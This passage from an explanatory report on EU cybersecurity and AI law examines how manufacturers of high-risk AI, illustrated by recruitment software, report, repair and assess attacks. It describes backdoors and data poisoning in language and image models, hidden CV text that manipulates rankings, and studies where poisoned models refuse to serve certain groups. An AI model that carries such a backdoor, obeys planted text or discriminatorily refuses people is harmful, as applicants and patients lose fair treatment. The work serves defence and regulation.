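The AI Act imposes a separate duty to report *serious incidents*. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The last column below gives the deadlines in the Act as adopted in 2024.

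| | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident | Serious incident under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Main report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available | One month after the 72-hour report | No fixed deadline |
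| Who receives it | National response team and ENISA | National response team and ENISA | Market surveillance authority |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's monitoring and incident duties. The requirements for recruitment software begin only in December 2027, so it is unclear what providers of that software must report before then.

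Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines both run from when the manufacturer becomes aware. In the Commission's view, this happens when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting platform does not record when this happens, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so the manufacturer has to keep its own evidence of the time.

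For an AI component, the initial assessment could take weeks. If one college's graduates score badly, for example, the cause may be poisoned data, biased but genuine records, or chance. A manufacturer could use uncertainty about the cause to postpone its report, so it should decide in advance who makes the assessment and how long they may take.

If a manufacturer becomes certain at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a backdoor, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the main report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a filter for the trigger on Friday, the final report is due two weeks later. The manufacturer probably won't have a retrained model until long after that, so the final report may describe a temporary measure.

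### Is a reusable adversarial input an actively exploited vulnerability?

Suppose someone sells a paragraph of hidden text that lifts almost any CV into the software's top 20. If employers find the text in real applications, the manufacturer should probably report it, because the weakness is in the product, the evidence is reliable, and applicants have no permission to instruct the model. The seller is probably a "malicious actor", but it is less certain that an applicant who buys the text is one.

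If a researcher finds the same paragraph and tells only the manufacturer, the manufacturer has no duty to report it. The European Commission explains that weaknesses found in good-faith testing do not have to be reported unless there is evidence of malicious use. Once the researcher publishes the text, the manufacturer should look for it in new applications.

An input that worked only once is a harder case. Musser and colleagues note that weaknesses in AI systems can be short-lived or depend on context, so an attack may fail on a model that has since been retrained, or on another customer's fine-tuned copy. If every CV that received too high a score had to be reported, the authorities would receive thousands of reports about a general property of machine learning. A workable test is whether the attacker has a method that others could repeat on the current product. This test is an interpretation,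 since neither the Act nor the Commission's FAQs settle the point.

### When is poison in a shared dataset an incident?

Suppose the maintainers of a public dataset discover 400 planted documents. Poisoning the dataset is an attack, but it is not automatically an incident in every product trained on it. The manufacturer first has to check whether its model, or its supplier's, was trained on the affected version.

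If it did, the manufacturer may still have no evidence that anyone has used the backdoor, in which case the vulnerability would not count as actively exploited in its product. The other category, severe incidents, is broader because it includes events that *could* harm the product's functions. The preamble to the Act describes severe incidents as ones that affect a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance in a way that could increase the risk to users. An intruder poisoning the manufacturer's own fine-tuning records fits that description well, even before anyone uses the trigger. Poisoning of a public dataset fits less clearly, but a manufacturer that has confirmed a working backdoor in its model would be wise to report it.

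The reporting rules leave a gap when nobody has confirmed an attack. Fifty companies might train on the same poisoned data, each with too little evidence to report, and the dataset's maintainers may have no duty to report because a dataset is not software. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* suggests voluntary reporting when a company is unsure how to classify an event. ENISA plans to add voluntary reports to the platform later, so for now a company would have to contact its national team another way.

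The AI Act could apply without proof of an attack. If poisoned or merely biased data led the software to discriminate against women, the breach of their rights could itself be a serious incident. But a backdoor that has not yet harmed anyone would not count as a serious incident.

### Choosing a repair

The first step is to limit the damage, for example by switching the software to its fallback while the manufacturer investigates. According to the European Commission, the remedy depends on the risk and may be a workaround or instructions for disabling a feature rather than a patch. In exceptional cases, when no remedy is adequate, the manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall the product.

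| Repair | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | The poison arrived after that version | No use if the original pre-trained model was poisoned, and it undoes later security fixes |
| Filtering | The manufacturer knows the trigger or the attacker's wording | The model is still poisoned, and attackers can change their wording |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | The manufacturer needs to weaken the behaviour quickly | The backdoor may survive |
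| Retraining from clean data | The manufacturer can identify the poison | Slow, and any poison it misses goes back in |
| Machine unlearning | Retraining would cost too much | Often fails to remove poison |

These repairs work best in sequence. A manufacturer could filter out inputs containing the trigger on the first day, roll back within the week if it has an earlier version it can trust, and then retrain. It needs to find most of the poisoned records before retraining, because a few hundred left in the data could create a simple backdoor again.

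### Can a model unlearn poison?

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training records without the cost of full retraining. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, define success by comparison with a model trained from scratch without those records. Let R be the retrained model, U the unlearned one, and B any property a model might have, such as containing a backdoor. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so each model has the property with some probability. For every B, unlearning must satisfy

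$$P(U \in B) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(R \in B) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P(R \in B) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(U \in B) + \delta$$

Smaller values of ε and δ mean a closer match. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. If retraining would never produce the backdoor and δ is 0.01, the unlearned model has at most a 1% chance of containing it. The guarantee covers only the records the manufacturer chose to remove. If the manufacturer overlooked some poisoned records, R may contain the backdoor too.

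Nobody can feasibly measure how close the two probabilities are for large models, so researchers check for symptoms instead, such as whether the trigger still works. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several approximate methods this way on image classifiers and language models, and found that they failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget.

A year later, Marino and colleagues cited some experiments in which unlearning had removed poison, but concluded that current methods "mostly fail" at it. Poisoned records are hard to find, and removing their effect can damage what the model learned from clean ones. Newer methods may do better, but a manufacturer should ask for evidence that they work on its kind of model and against the kind of poison it faces.

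Attackers can also exploit unlearning by sending fake deletion requests. Someone posing as former applicants from one college might get those applicants' genuine records removed, which could make the model less accurate for that college's graduates.

### Why a patch is a poor model for repairing weights

A programmer can add a missing password check by changing a few lines of code, then test whether the change fixes the vulnerability. The rest of the program mostly behaves as before, and the same patch works on every copy of that version.

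Retraining can change every weight in a model, so the new version may rank honest applicants differently, and the manufacturer has to repeat its attack and accuracy tests. If 40 employers have fine-tuned their own copies, the manufacturer may have to repair 40 different models. If nobody knows the trigger, no test can prove that the backdoor is gone.

A new model can also cause problems for people who did nothing wrong. If an employer installs it halfway through a recruitment round, two equally qualified applicants may get different scores because one applied a day later. The employer should rescore every applicant in that round with the same version.

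The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from functional ones where technically feasible. This is easy when fixing a password check but hardly possible when retraining a model that ranks, because retraining changes the rankings. The European Commission accepts combined updates when a security fix needs a functional change. It also says the manufacturer is not responsible under the Act if a user fails to install an update, so some employers might keep using a poisoned model for months.

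The code around the model can still be patched like other software. A manufacturer can quickly remove a permission or block a known trigger, and should do so without waiting for new weights.

### Events that should reopen the risk assessment

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system changed in this way needs a new conformity assessment. Schnurr (2026) uses recruitment software to explain when a change meets this definition in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

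The threshold for reopening the risk assessment should be much lower. The table applies both to the recruitment software.

| Event | Why reopen the risk assessment | Substantial modification under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on another year of applications | The new records may contain poison | Probably not if planned and within set limits |
| A new data source, such as attendance records | Other people can now influence the training data | Possibly |
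| The supplier's new model version | Old test results may no longer apply | Possibly, especially if accuracy changes a lot |
| A newly published attack | An attack may have become easier | No, because the product has not changed |
| Use for promotions as well as hiring | Different people have a motive to attack, and different people could suffer | Probably |

Changing a setting may alter a system's risks even if the code and training data stay the same. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. In another, a hospital uses one system's risk scores to set the alarm thresholds of a second system. An update to the first could make the second less reliable, even though the second has not changed. The first system's manufacturer should therefore ask which other systems use its scores.

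Providers can reduce the number of new conformity assessments by planning for changes. The recruitment company could state that it will retrain every year on the same kind of records and set limits for attack success and for differences between groups. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. The limits should be specific enough for a retrained model to fail them, because a plan that allowed any new data or model would defeat the purpose.

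Under a similar test in the Cyber Resilience Act, an emergency repair can count as a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the July guidance, a security update may qualify if it creates new risks that the manufacturer did not foresee, for example by materially changing data flows. A manufacturer might remove a backdoor by replacing a poisoned model on employers' servers with a clean one in its own cloud. Applicants' CVs would then go to the manufacturer's cloud instead of staying on the employers' servers.

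### How long must support last?

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or longer if people are likely to use the product for longer. The period can be under five years only if the expected use is shorter. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer must reconsider the period, but according to Orrick it does not automatically restart.

A manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions may fix vulnerabilities only in the newest one, provided users of older versions can switch to it free of charge and without extra hardware or software costs. AI components could easily fail that condition. If the new model needs a graphics processor that employers' servers lack, the manufacturer has to keep repairing the old model or offer a version that runs on those servers.

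The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep reporting attacks after support ends, but not to keep fixing their products. If the recruitment company's support ends in December 2032 and it learns in 2034 that criminals are using a backdoor, it must report this and warn the affected users, but it doesn't have to fix the model. Employers should therefore plan to replace the software before support ends.

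### Who tells the applicants?

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If a manufacturer does not do so in time, the national response team may inform them instead. In the recruitment example, the users are employers. The Act's preamble includes security breaches that affect "any other natural or legal persons" in its description of exploited vulnerabilities, so harm to an applicant can help trigger a report, but the applicant does not receive it.

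The AI Act does not clearly fill this gap. A provider that corrects a non-compliant system must inform deployers, but the provision doesn't mention the people the system has assessed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may help, because the organisation responsible for personal data, here the employer, generally has to tell people when a security breach alters their data and puts them at high risk. An intruder who changes stored scores would probably cause such a breach. It is less clear whether the rule covers a poisoned model that calculated the wrong score, because nobody altered an existing record.

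Finding the affected applicants is also difficult. Suppose a poisoned model ranked 12,000 people for 60 vacancies, and a clean model's top 20 lists for those vacancies include 150 people the poisoned model left out. Two clean models might differ on 100 places even without an attack, so the employer cannot tell which of the 150 lost out because of the poisoning. It could still write to all of them and offer to have a recruiter review their applications.

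The manufacturer cannot rescore and contact applicants alone because it has neither their applications nor their addresses. It can tell the employer which versions were poisoned and when, and supply a clean model for rescoring. The employer needs a record of which version scored each person. It also needs the original applications, which it may already have deleted to comply with data protection law. Before the software goes into use, the two companies should therefore agree how long to keep these records and who will contact applicants.

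## How can an attack on an AI component harm fundamental rights?

An attack can harm fundamental rights by changing what the AI component produces. Somebody then acts on that output, and the action affects a person who holds a right. For example, applicants whom a poisoned model kept off a shortlist can have lost something the law protects, even if they never learn of it. The table shows these steps in one invented case for each of the three security properties.

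| | Lost integrity | Lost confidentiality | Lost availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Someone poisons the recruitment software's training records | Someone queries an assistant trained on old applications until it repeats them | Someone floods a benefits office's claim-checking model with slow queries |
| Output | Women's scores fall | The answers contain passages from applicants' files | Claims get no result |
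| Decision or action | Recruiters interview fewer qualified women | The attacker sells the passages | The office postpones payments |
| Affected person | A woman who would have had an interview | An applicant who mentioned an illness | A claimant who cannot pay the rent |
| Right | Non-discrimination | Privacy and data protection | Social assistance and good administration |

Any step between an attack and the harm to fundamental rights can fail. For example, an attack on a recruitment tool might lower women's scores and push 60 qualified women out of the top 20 for their vacancies. If recruiters read further down the lists and pick out 45 of them, only 15 lose an interview.

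A breach of confidentiality can harm people without causing a wrong decision, so the chain from attack to harm is shorter. This includes breaches of the documents a model looks up. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on systems that use such documents, describes privacy attacks that extract sensitive information from the document store without trying to change the system's answers. An employer cannot take back a copied medical history, though it could restore a falsified document.

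Attackers can also make a component reveal information it was not built to reveal. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, used only queries to turn a filter for sexual images into a classifier of demographic groups. They searched for changes to photographs of faces that made the filter respond differently to different groups. The attack leaked nothing from the training records, but an outsider could use a company's content filter in this way to sort people by demographic group.

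When an attack stops a benefits system, delays can continue after the attack ends. If an office receives 1,000 claims a day and its staff can check 200 by hand, 8,000 claims are waiting after ten days. If the restored system can handle 1,300 a day, clearing the backlog takes another 27 days. The EU Charter's right to good administration, which includes a decision within a reasonable time, binds the EU's institutions. National authorities have a similar duty under general principles of EU law when they apply that law, but for many benefits the claimant would rely on national rules.

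A service can also fail for some people while it works for everyone else. *FIDA* (2026), a study of backdoors in face recognition, warns that a backdoor could deny some groups service in an identity check if it activates more readily for them. Its experiments compared attack success across five racial groups but did not measure the resulting harm.

### Why total accuracy can stay flat

A model's total error rate is the average of its error rates for each group, weighted by the size of the group. For a small group that makes up a share w of the test cases,

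$$e_{\text{total}} = w\,e_{\text{group}} + (1-w)\,e_{\text{others}}$$

Suppose a manufacturer tests the recruitment software on 2,000 applications, 100 of them from people with a disability. The model is wrong about 10% of applicants in each group. An attack then raises the error rate for disabled applicants to 40%.

| | Errors among 100 disabled applicants | Errors among 1,900 others | Total accuracy |
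|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 190 | 90% |
| After the attack | 40 | 190 | 88.5% |
| After the attack, with a better model for the others | 40 | 160 | 90% |

A manufacturer could easily dismiss a fall of 1.5 points, because a test of this size is accurate only to about 1.3 points either way. If the same update also improves the model for everyone else, as in the last row, the total does not change. The manufacturer would see the problem at once if it tested the 100 applications separately, but to do that it would have to know which applicants have a disability.

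A lack of demographic labels can favour the attacker. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that models can infer patients' demographic characteristics from medical images. An attacker could use such a model to pick out a group in a dataset without these labels, while a developer who lacks them would struggle to compare the groups' error rates.

Their experiment used 26,684 chest X-rays. For one age or sex group at a time, the team relabelled as clear between 5% and 100% of the X-rays that showed signs of pneumonia. The resulting models missed more cases in the targeted group, while their overall performance held up. When the team targeted women, the models also showed the bias on two datasets from other sources.

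### Attacks aimed at groups

Research on this kind of attack dates from 2020. In the poisoning formula given earlier, the attacker wants the trained model θ* to be as wrong as possible on clean examples. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, kept that structure but changed the attacker's goal:

$$\max_{x_c} \; \sum_{k \in u} \ell(x_k, +1, \theta^{\star}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in p} \ell(x_j, -1, \theta^{\star})$$

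Here x_c is a poisoned record, u is the disadvantaged group and p is the advantaged group. The function ℓ measures the model's error as if the right answer were "accept" (+1) for everyone in u and "reject" (−1) for everyone in p. Making this error large pushes the model to reject people in u and accept people in p. The factor λ corrects for the groups' different sizes.

Solans and colleagues described the result using the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If an attack cut women's interview rate from 36% to 24% while men's stayed at 40%, the ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

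The team tested the attack on invented data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida that researchers use to predict rearrest. The attack made the models less fair, with a smaller effect on accuracy, even when the attacker had only similar data and no access to the model. Without that access, however, the attack became erratic once poison exceeded about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough for a developer to notice. An attack designed only to lower accuracy did much less damage to fairness. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2020) makes the same point using COMPAS and two other datasets. A manufacturer that tests its product only against general poisoning could therefore miss its weakness to poisoning aimed at a group.

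*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler method, in which the attacker adds wrongly labelled records resembling those of one group to the training data. The number of records needed depends on the group's size, so attacking a small group takes few. In a test on US income data, the model's accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% after two false records were added for every genuine one from that group. The groups in that test had at most 100 records each, so no attack needed more than 200 false ones, but percentages for such small groups are rough.

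In a test on photographs of faces, adding 29 false records to 7,000 genuine ones (about 0.4%) raised the error rate for one group by 50 percentage points. Accuracy fell by an average of 38.5 points for the five most vulnerable groups, compared with 2.9 points for everyone else. Software formed these groups by clustering similar images, so they may not match groups that the law protects. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in the income data differ widely in how easy they are to poison, even when the attacks are stronger.

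Three more recent studies show how varied these attacks have become. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, attacked simple classifiers and measured the gap between men's and women's error rates. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, discussed earlier, trained language models to refuse to help certain people. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, planted a backdoor that makes a model misread medical images of patients of one sex.

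| Study | Data | Poison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Tong | Credit, drug-use and reoffending records | As many false records as genuine ones | The gap in error rates grew by 16 to 83 percentage points |
| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* | Questions to a medical chatbot | 1% | The model refused 23% of questions from South Asian patients |
| *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* | CVs that fitted the job | 1% | The software rejected 27% of one university's graduates, against 2% when the same CVs named another university |
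| Luo and Shu | Skin images | 10% | With the trigger, the model was right for 62% of women and 93% of men |

Chan and Tong's results are the least worrying for a manufacturer that tests its models. With half of the final training data poisoned, accuracy fell by at least 18 points in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, a drop that testing would probably reveal.

The CV experiment is the closest to the recruitment software. The language model summarised each CV, then judged the candidate from the summary. The poisoned model refused to summarise CVs from the targeted university, so those candidates appeared to have no qualifications. A recruiter could have noticed the refusal by reading the summary, but not from the ranking alone. The experiment targeted a university rather than a protected group, but an attacker could choose a university whose graduates mostly share an ethnic origin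 or religion.

Luo and Shu's backdoor is harder to find. Without the trigger, the model answered correctly for 96% of women and 95% of men, so it would have passed a fairness check on ordinary images. The figures in the table were measured after two rounds of further training on clean data. The same training had reduced the gap from two older attacks to about 10 points or less. But the attacker has to supply the model, and somebody has to add the trigger to both the image and the question, which rules out most outsiders.

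An attacker who can only add documents for a model to look up may still be able to increase its bias. In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote documents that seem neutral but lean towards a stereotype, such as one about who is good at maths. They then used the model's biased answers to write more of them. Filters that look for false or openly offensive statements are poorly suited to finding such text.

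Attackers can also exploit federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a model together by exchanging changes to its weights instead of patients' records. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) describes how one dishonest participant can harm chosen groups while the shared model stays accurate overall. According to *Fairis* (2026), the strongest result for an attack of this kind was a 90% relative increase in disparity, which would turn a gap of 5 percentage points into 9.5.

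These experiments measured only the model's output or a simulated decision. None of them followed patients who missed treatment or applicants who lost a job, so assessors cannot use them to estimate how often doctors or recruiters would catch the error. The real attacks described earlier do not provide this information either. The Shanghai face-verification fraud comes closest, but its main victim was the tax authority, and the people in the photographs had lost control of their pictures before the attack began. There is good evidence that attackers could harm a chosen group, but it gives no basis for estimating how many people they have harmed.

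### When nobody can prove the decision was manipulated

The right to an effective remedy depends on the victim having some reason to complain. Suppose qualified women normally get an interview 20% of the time and a poisoned model halves that rate. A woman's chance of rejection rises from 80% to 90%. If she had put the chance of poisoning at 1%, a single rejection should raise her estimate only to about 1.1%. Across 1,000 women, the drop from 200 interviews to 100 would be obvious, but only the employer has those records.

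A complaint may not uncover the attack either. If the employer runs the CV again after the manufacturer has replaced the model, the new score may look fair. If the poisoned model has a backdoor, even that model gives a normal score when the test copy of the CV lacks the trigger. The written justification for the original score doesn't help uncover the attack, because the poisoned model produced it too.

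EU discrimination law makes this somewhat easier. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. The claimant doesn't have to show whether an attacker or biased historical data caused the low scores. She still needs those initial facts, though, and she will have few of them if nobody has noticed the attack.

A manufacturer therefore has to prepare for complaints before it knows of any attack. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal written for the Council of Europe, includes access to remedy in the impact assessment and involves affected people throughout a project. For the recruitment software, this could mean telling applicants that a model ranked them, letting them request a human review, and having the reviewer read the CV without seeing the score.

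### Defences that protect some people less than others

Adversarial training can make a model less fair. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) lists larger performance gaps between classes as one of its side effects. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy under attack varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes. Those classes were types of images rather than groups of people, but *FairSAM* (2025) cites other work in which a model's resistance to attack also differed between demographic groups. A product could therefore pass a test of average robustness even though attacks still succeed easily against one group.

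Correcting a model for unfairness can make it easier to attack. Giving an under-represented group more influence in training can move its members closer to the model's boundary between "accept" and "reject", according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*. A smaller change to the input is then enough to reverse the decision. The manufacturer should repeat its attack tests for each group after any such correction, though this risk isn't a good reason to leave a model biased.

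Filters that remove suspicious training data can discard genuine records from minorities because those records are unusual too. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants have foreign diplomas, and a filter removes the 300 most unusual records. If 120 of those come from applicants with foreign diplomas, the model loses 60% of its training data on that group but less than 2% of its data on other applicants.

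*Like Oil and Water* (2025) observed this effect in an experiment with bird photographs, where the minority groups were unusual kinds of picture. The filter removed nearly all the poisoned examples but also many from the minority groups. Accuracy for the worst-served group was up to almost 40 points lower than with training methods designed to protect such groups. Total accuracy made the filter look better than it was, for the same reason that it can hide an attack.

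A more careful filter could look for outliers within each group instead of across the whole dataset. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes this because poison aimed at a group can resemble genuine records closely enough to get past common filters. An applicant with a foreign diploma would then be compared only with other applicants who have one. The method again requires the manufacturer to know who belongs to which group, and a group with only a handful of records provides little basis for comparison.

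In federated learning, the outlier may be a whole institution, such as a children's hospital whose changes may look suspicious because its patients differ from everyone else's. Small partnerships also have fewer defences to choose from. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) explains that Krum, a method that keeps only the change closest to its neighbours, needs at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers. A partnership therefore needs at least five members to tolerate one dishonest hospital.

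Checks on inputs can also cause false alarms. *FIDA* used ordinary facial features as triggers, including glasses, facial hair and lip colour. A detector that blocked faces with these features would stop many honest users, and would affect some groups more than others. The study leaves measuring those false alarms to future work.

Logging applications helps defend against attacks but directly reduces applicants' privacy. An employer with 60 vacancies a year and 400 applications for each would have to store 24,000 CVs a year to rescore them after an attack, many from people it never met. The store would itself become a target, and the extraction attacks in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* suggest that it would be especially exposed if a language model could search it. The employer could prevent the model from searching the log, restrict access, and delete each application once the time limit for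 a legal challenge has passed. Deleting earlier would protect privacy better but could destroy evidence that an applicant needs.

### People who poison data to protect themselves

Some people poison data or evade a model without intending harm. A team at the University of Chicago developed three well-known tools that people can use on their own pictures. Fawkes slightly alters photographs before someone posts them, so that a face recognition system trained on them learns the wrong features for that person. Glaze alters artworks so that a model trained on them has difficulty imitating the artist's style. Nightshade is designed to damage the model itself. Training on enough altered pictures of dogs could lead an image generator to draw something else when any user asks for a dog. Some people also wear make-up or patterned clothing to avoid face recognition, which is evasion rather than poisoning.

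The case for these tools rests on consent. Artists and people who post family photographs usually cannot stop a company from collecting their pictures, and may never find out that it did. The altered pictures affect a model only if somebody trains on them. Nightshade's developers present it as a way to make training on unlicensed work more expensive, so that companies have more reason to pay for a licence.

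One objection to tools such as Fawkes and Glaze is that their protection may not last. A person cannot alter photographs a company has already copied, and the company can keep the altered ones until it has a model that they don't fool. Researchers have trained face recognition systems to withstand Fawkes and have found ways to undo much of Glaze's effect. Someone who trusted the tools might post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

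Another objection is that data poisoning can affect bystanders. Fawkes and Glaze mainly affect what a model learns about one person's face or style, but Nightshade is meant to affect every user of the model, including those who had no part in collecting the pictures. If a public dataset contained enough Nightshade images, a developer of software for blind people could train on them unknowingly. The argument from consent is therefore stronger for Fawkes and Glaze than for Nightshade. Evasion raises a similar problem, because a pattern that hides a peaceful protester from a camera would also hide someone whom a court has banned from a stadium.

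People can also use these methods to make a model fairer. Solans and colleagues mention "antidote" records, which developers add to training data to reduce unfairness, and Jagielski and colleagues cite work on letting users craft data that improves a model's performance for particular groups. An applicant who suspects that recruitment software penalises career breaks might also reword a CV to hide one. The manufacturer should check whether the applicant is right before treating this as an attack.

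Poisoned data is just as disruptive to a product when the person who added it had a good motive, so the manufacturer still has to look for it. The manufacturer can also reduce the motive for poisoning by training only on pictures and applications whose owners have agreed to that use.

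## Can a cyber-risk assessment account for harm to rights?

A manufacturer could test the recruitment software thoroughly and still write a risk assessment that barely mentions applicants, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act define risk differently. The Cyber Resilience Act defines it in terms of loss or disruption from an incident, which is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The AI Act defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

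| What happens | Loss or disruption from an incident? | Harm to rights? |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies applicants' files | Yes | Yes |
| An attack stops the software for an afternoon | Yes | Probably not |
| Poisoned records push qualified women down the rankings | Unclear, because the employer still fills its vacancies | Yes |
| Genuine but biased records have the same effect | No, because there was no incident | Yes |
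| A manager edits the criteria to exclude older applicants | Probably not, because the manager had permission | Yes |

Whether a cyber-risk assessment can account for harm to rights from poisoned records depends on whose losses count, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not specify. The Act defines a *significant* cybersecurity risk as one with a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe impact, and it mentions "non-material loss", which could include an applicant missing an interview. A manufacturer can therefore count applicants' losses, and probably should. But a security team that usually measures downtime and costs to customers could easily leave them out.

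Even this broad reading omits the last two cases in the table. Adding up losses can also hide who bears them. If an attack takes 50 interviews from women and gives them to men, the total number of interviews stays the same, though the women have suffered discrimination.

### Who has to assess rights

Under the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of high-risk AI products should consider fundamental rights "in accordance with" the AI Act. The AI Act divides that work between providers and deployers, and data protection law adds a separate assessment.

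| Rule | Who must assess | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 of the AI Act | The provider of any high-risk system | Throughout the system's life |
| Article 27 of the AI Act | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Before first use |
| Article 35 of the GDPR | The organisation that decides why and how to process personal data | Before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk |

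Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce these risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or information for deployers. For example, the recruitment company can't make recruiters read every application, but it can design the screen so that they see more than the top 20. A provider may combine this work with risk management required by other EU laws, so one document can cover both rights and cybersecurity.

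In the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, the deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority. In July 2026 the European Union simplified the assessment by letting deployers refer to, or copy from, their data protection assessment. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI, must also provide a questionnaire template.

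The amendment did not extend Article 27 to private employers in general. If a town council and a supermarket hire staff with the same recruitment software, an attack on the model could harm applicants to both, but only the council must do the assessment.

Article 26 still requires the supermarket to follow the manufacturer's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the software, monitor how it works, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system. None of these duties requires the supermarket to work out in advance how an attack could harm an applicant.

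Data protection law fills much of this gap. Software that systematically evaluates job applicants will usually require a data protection impact assessment, which has to consider people's rights and freedoms generally, including the risk of discrimination. However, an employer may treat the assessment as a privacy exercise and check who can open the files but not whether someone could have manipulated the rankings.

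### The manufacturer knows the attack, the employer knows the people

Suppose the manufacturer's tests show that a poisoning attack would push one in ten qualified women out of the top 20. How many of them would lose an interview depends on how far down the list recruiters read. The manufacturer doesn't know this, and the employer, which does, probably has no idea that the attack exists.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to tell the employer, in the instructions, what level of cybersecurity it has tested, which known circumstances could endanger fundamental rights and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. A deployer covered by Article 27 must use this information in its assessment. But Article 27 does not require the deployer to send its findings to the manufacturer, and the supermarket may have none to send.

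The manufacturer therefore has to find out about the people affected before release. It could study several employers that try an early version, then state its assumptions in the instructions. For example, it could say that it assumed recruiters read at least 50 applications for each vacancy. An employer whose recruiters read only 20 would then know that the assessment might understate the harm.

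Measuring the harm may also require sensitive data, such as which applicants have a disability. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the July 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. They may use it only when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Testing whether an attack harms one group more than others probably counts as bias detection, but the amendment does not mention attacks.

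### Can authorities protect rights after the sale?

The articles of the Cyber Resilience Act mention fundamental rights almost only in the rules on enforcement. One legal argument is that the Act therefore protects rights mainly by letting authorities take action against products already on the market. The main power to do so is in Article 57, which covers products that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Article 82 of the AI Act gives authorities a similar power over high-risk AI systems.

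| | Article 57, Cyber Resilience Act | Article 82, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Any product the Act covers | High-risk AI systems |
| What must be at risk | Compliance with laws that protect fundamental rights, among other interests | Fundamental rights themselves, health, safety or other public interests |
| Is a significant cybersecurity risk also necessary? | Apparently yes | No |
| Possible result | Changes to the product, withdrawal or recall | Changes to the product, withdrawal or recall |
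| Can the Commission take over from a national authority? | Yes, in exceptional circumstances | Article 82 gives it no such power |

Under Article 57, the risk must be to compliance with a law that protects a right, such as the GDPR or a ban on discrimination in hiring. Checking a product against these legal duties requires judgement because many of them are matters of degree, though it looks easier than assessing a risk to the right itself. For example, the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, and an authority has to decide how much is too much. A right that no specific law implements could also fall outside Article 57.

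The power could still supplement data protection law. A data protection authority can ban an organisation from processing data, which may stop people from using a product, but it cannot normally order a recall. For example, a fitness tracker might meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements but analyse its owner's health data without the explicit consent that the GDPR normally requires. If it also posed a significant cybersecurity risk, a market surveillance authority could order the manufacturer to change it or take it off the market.

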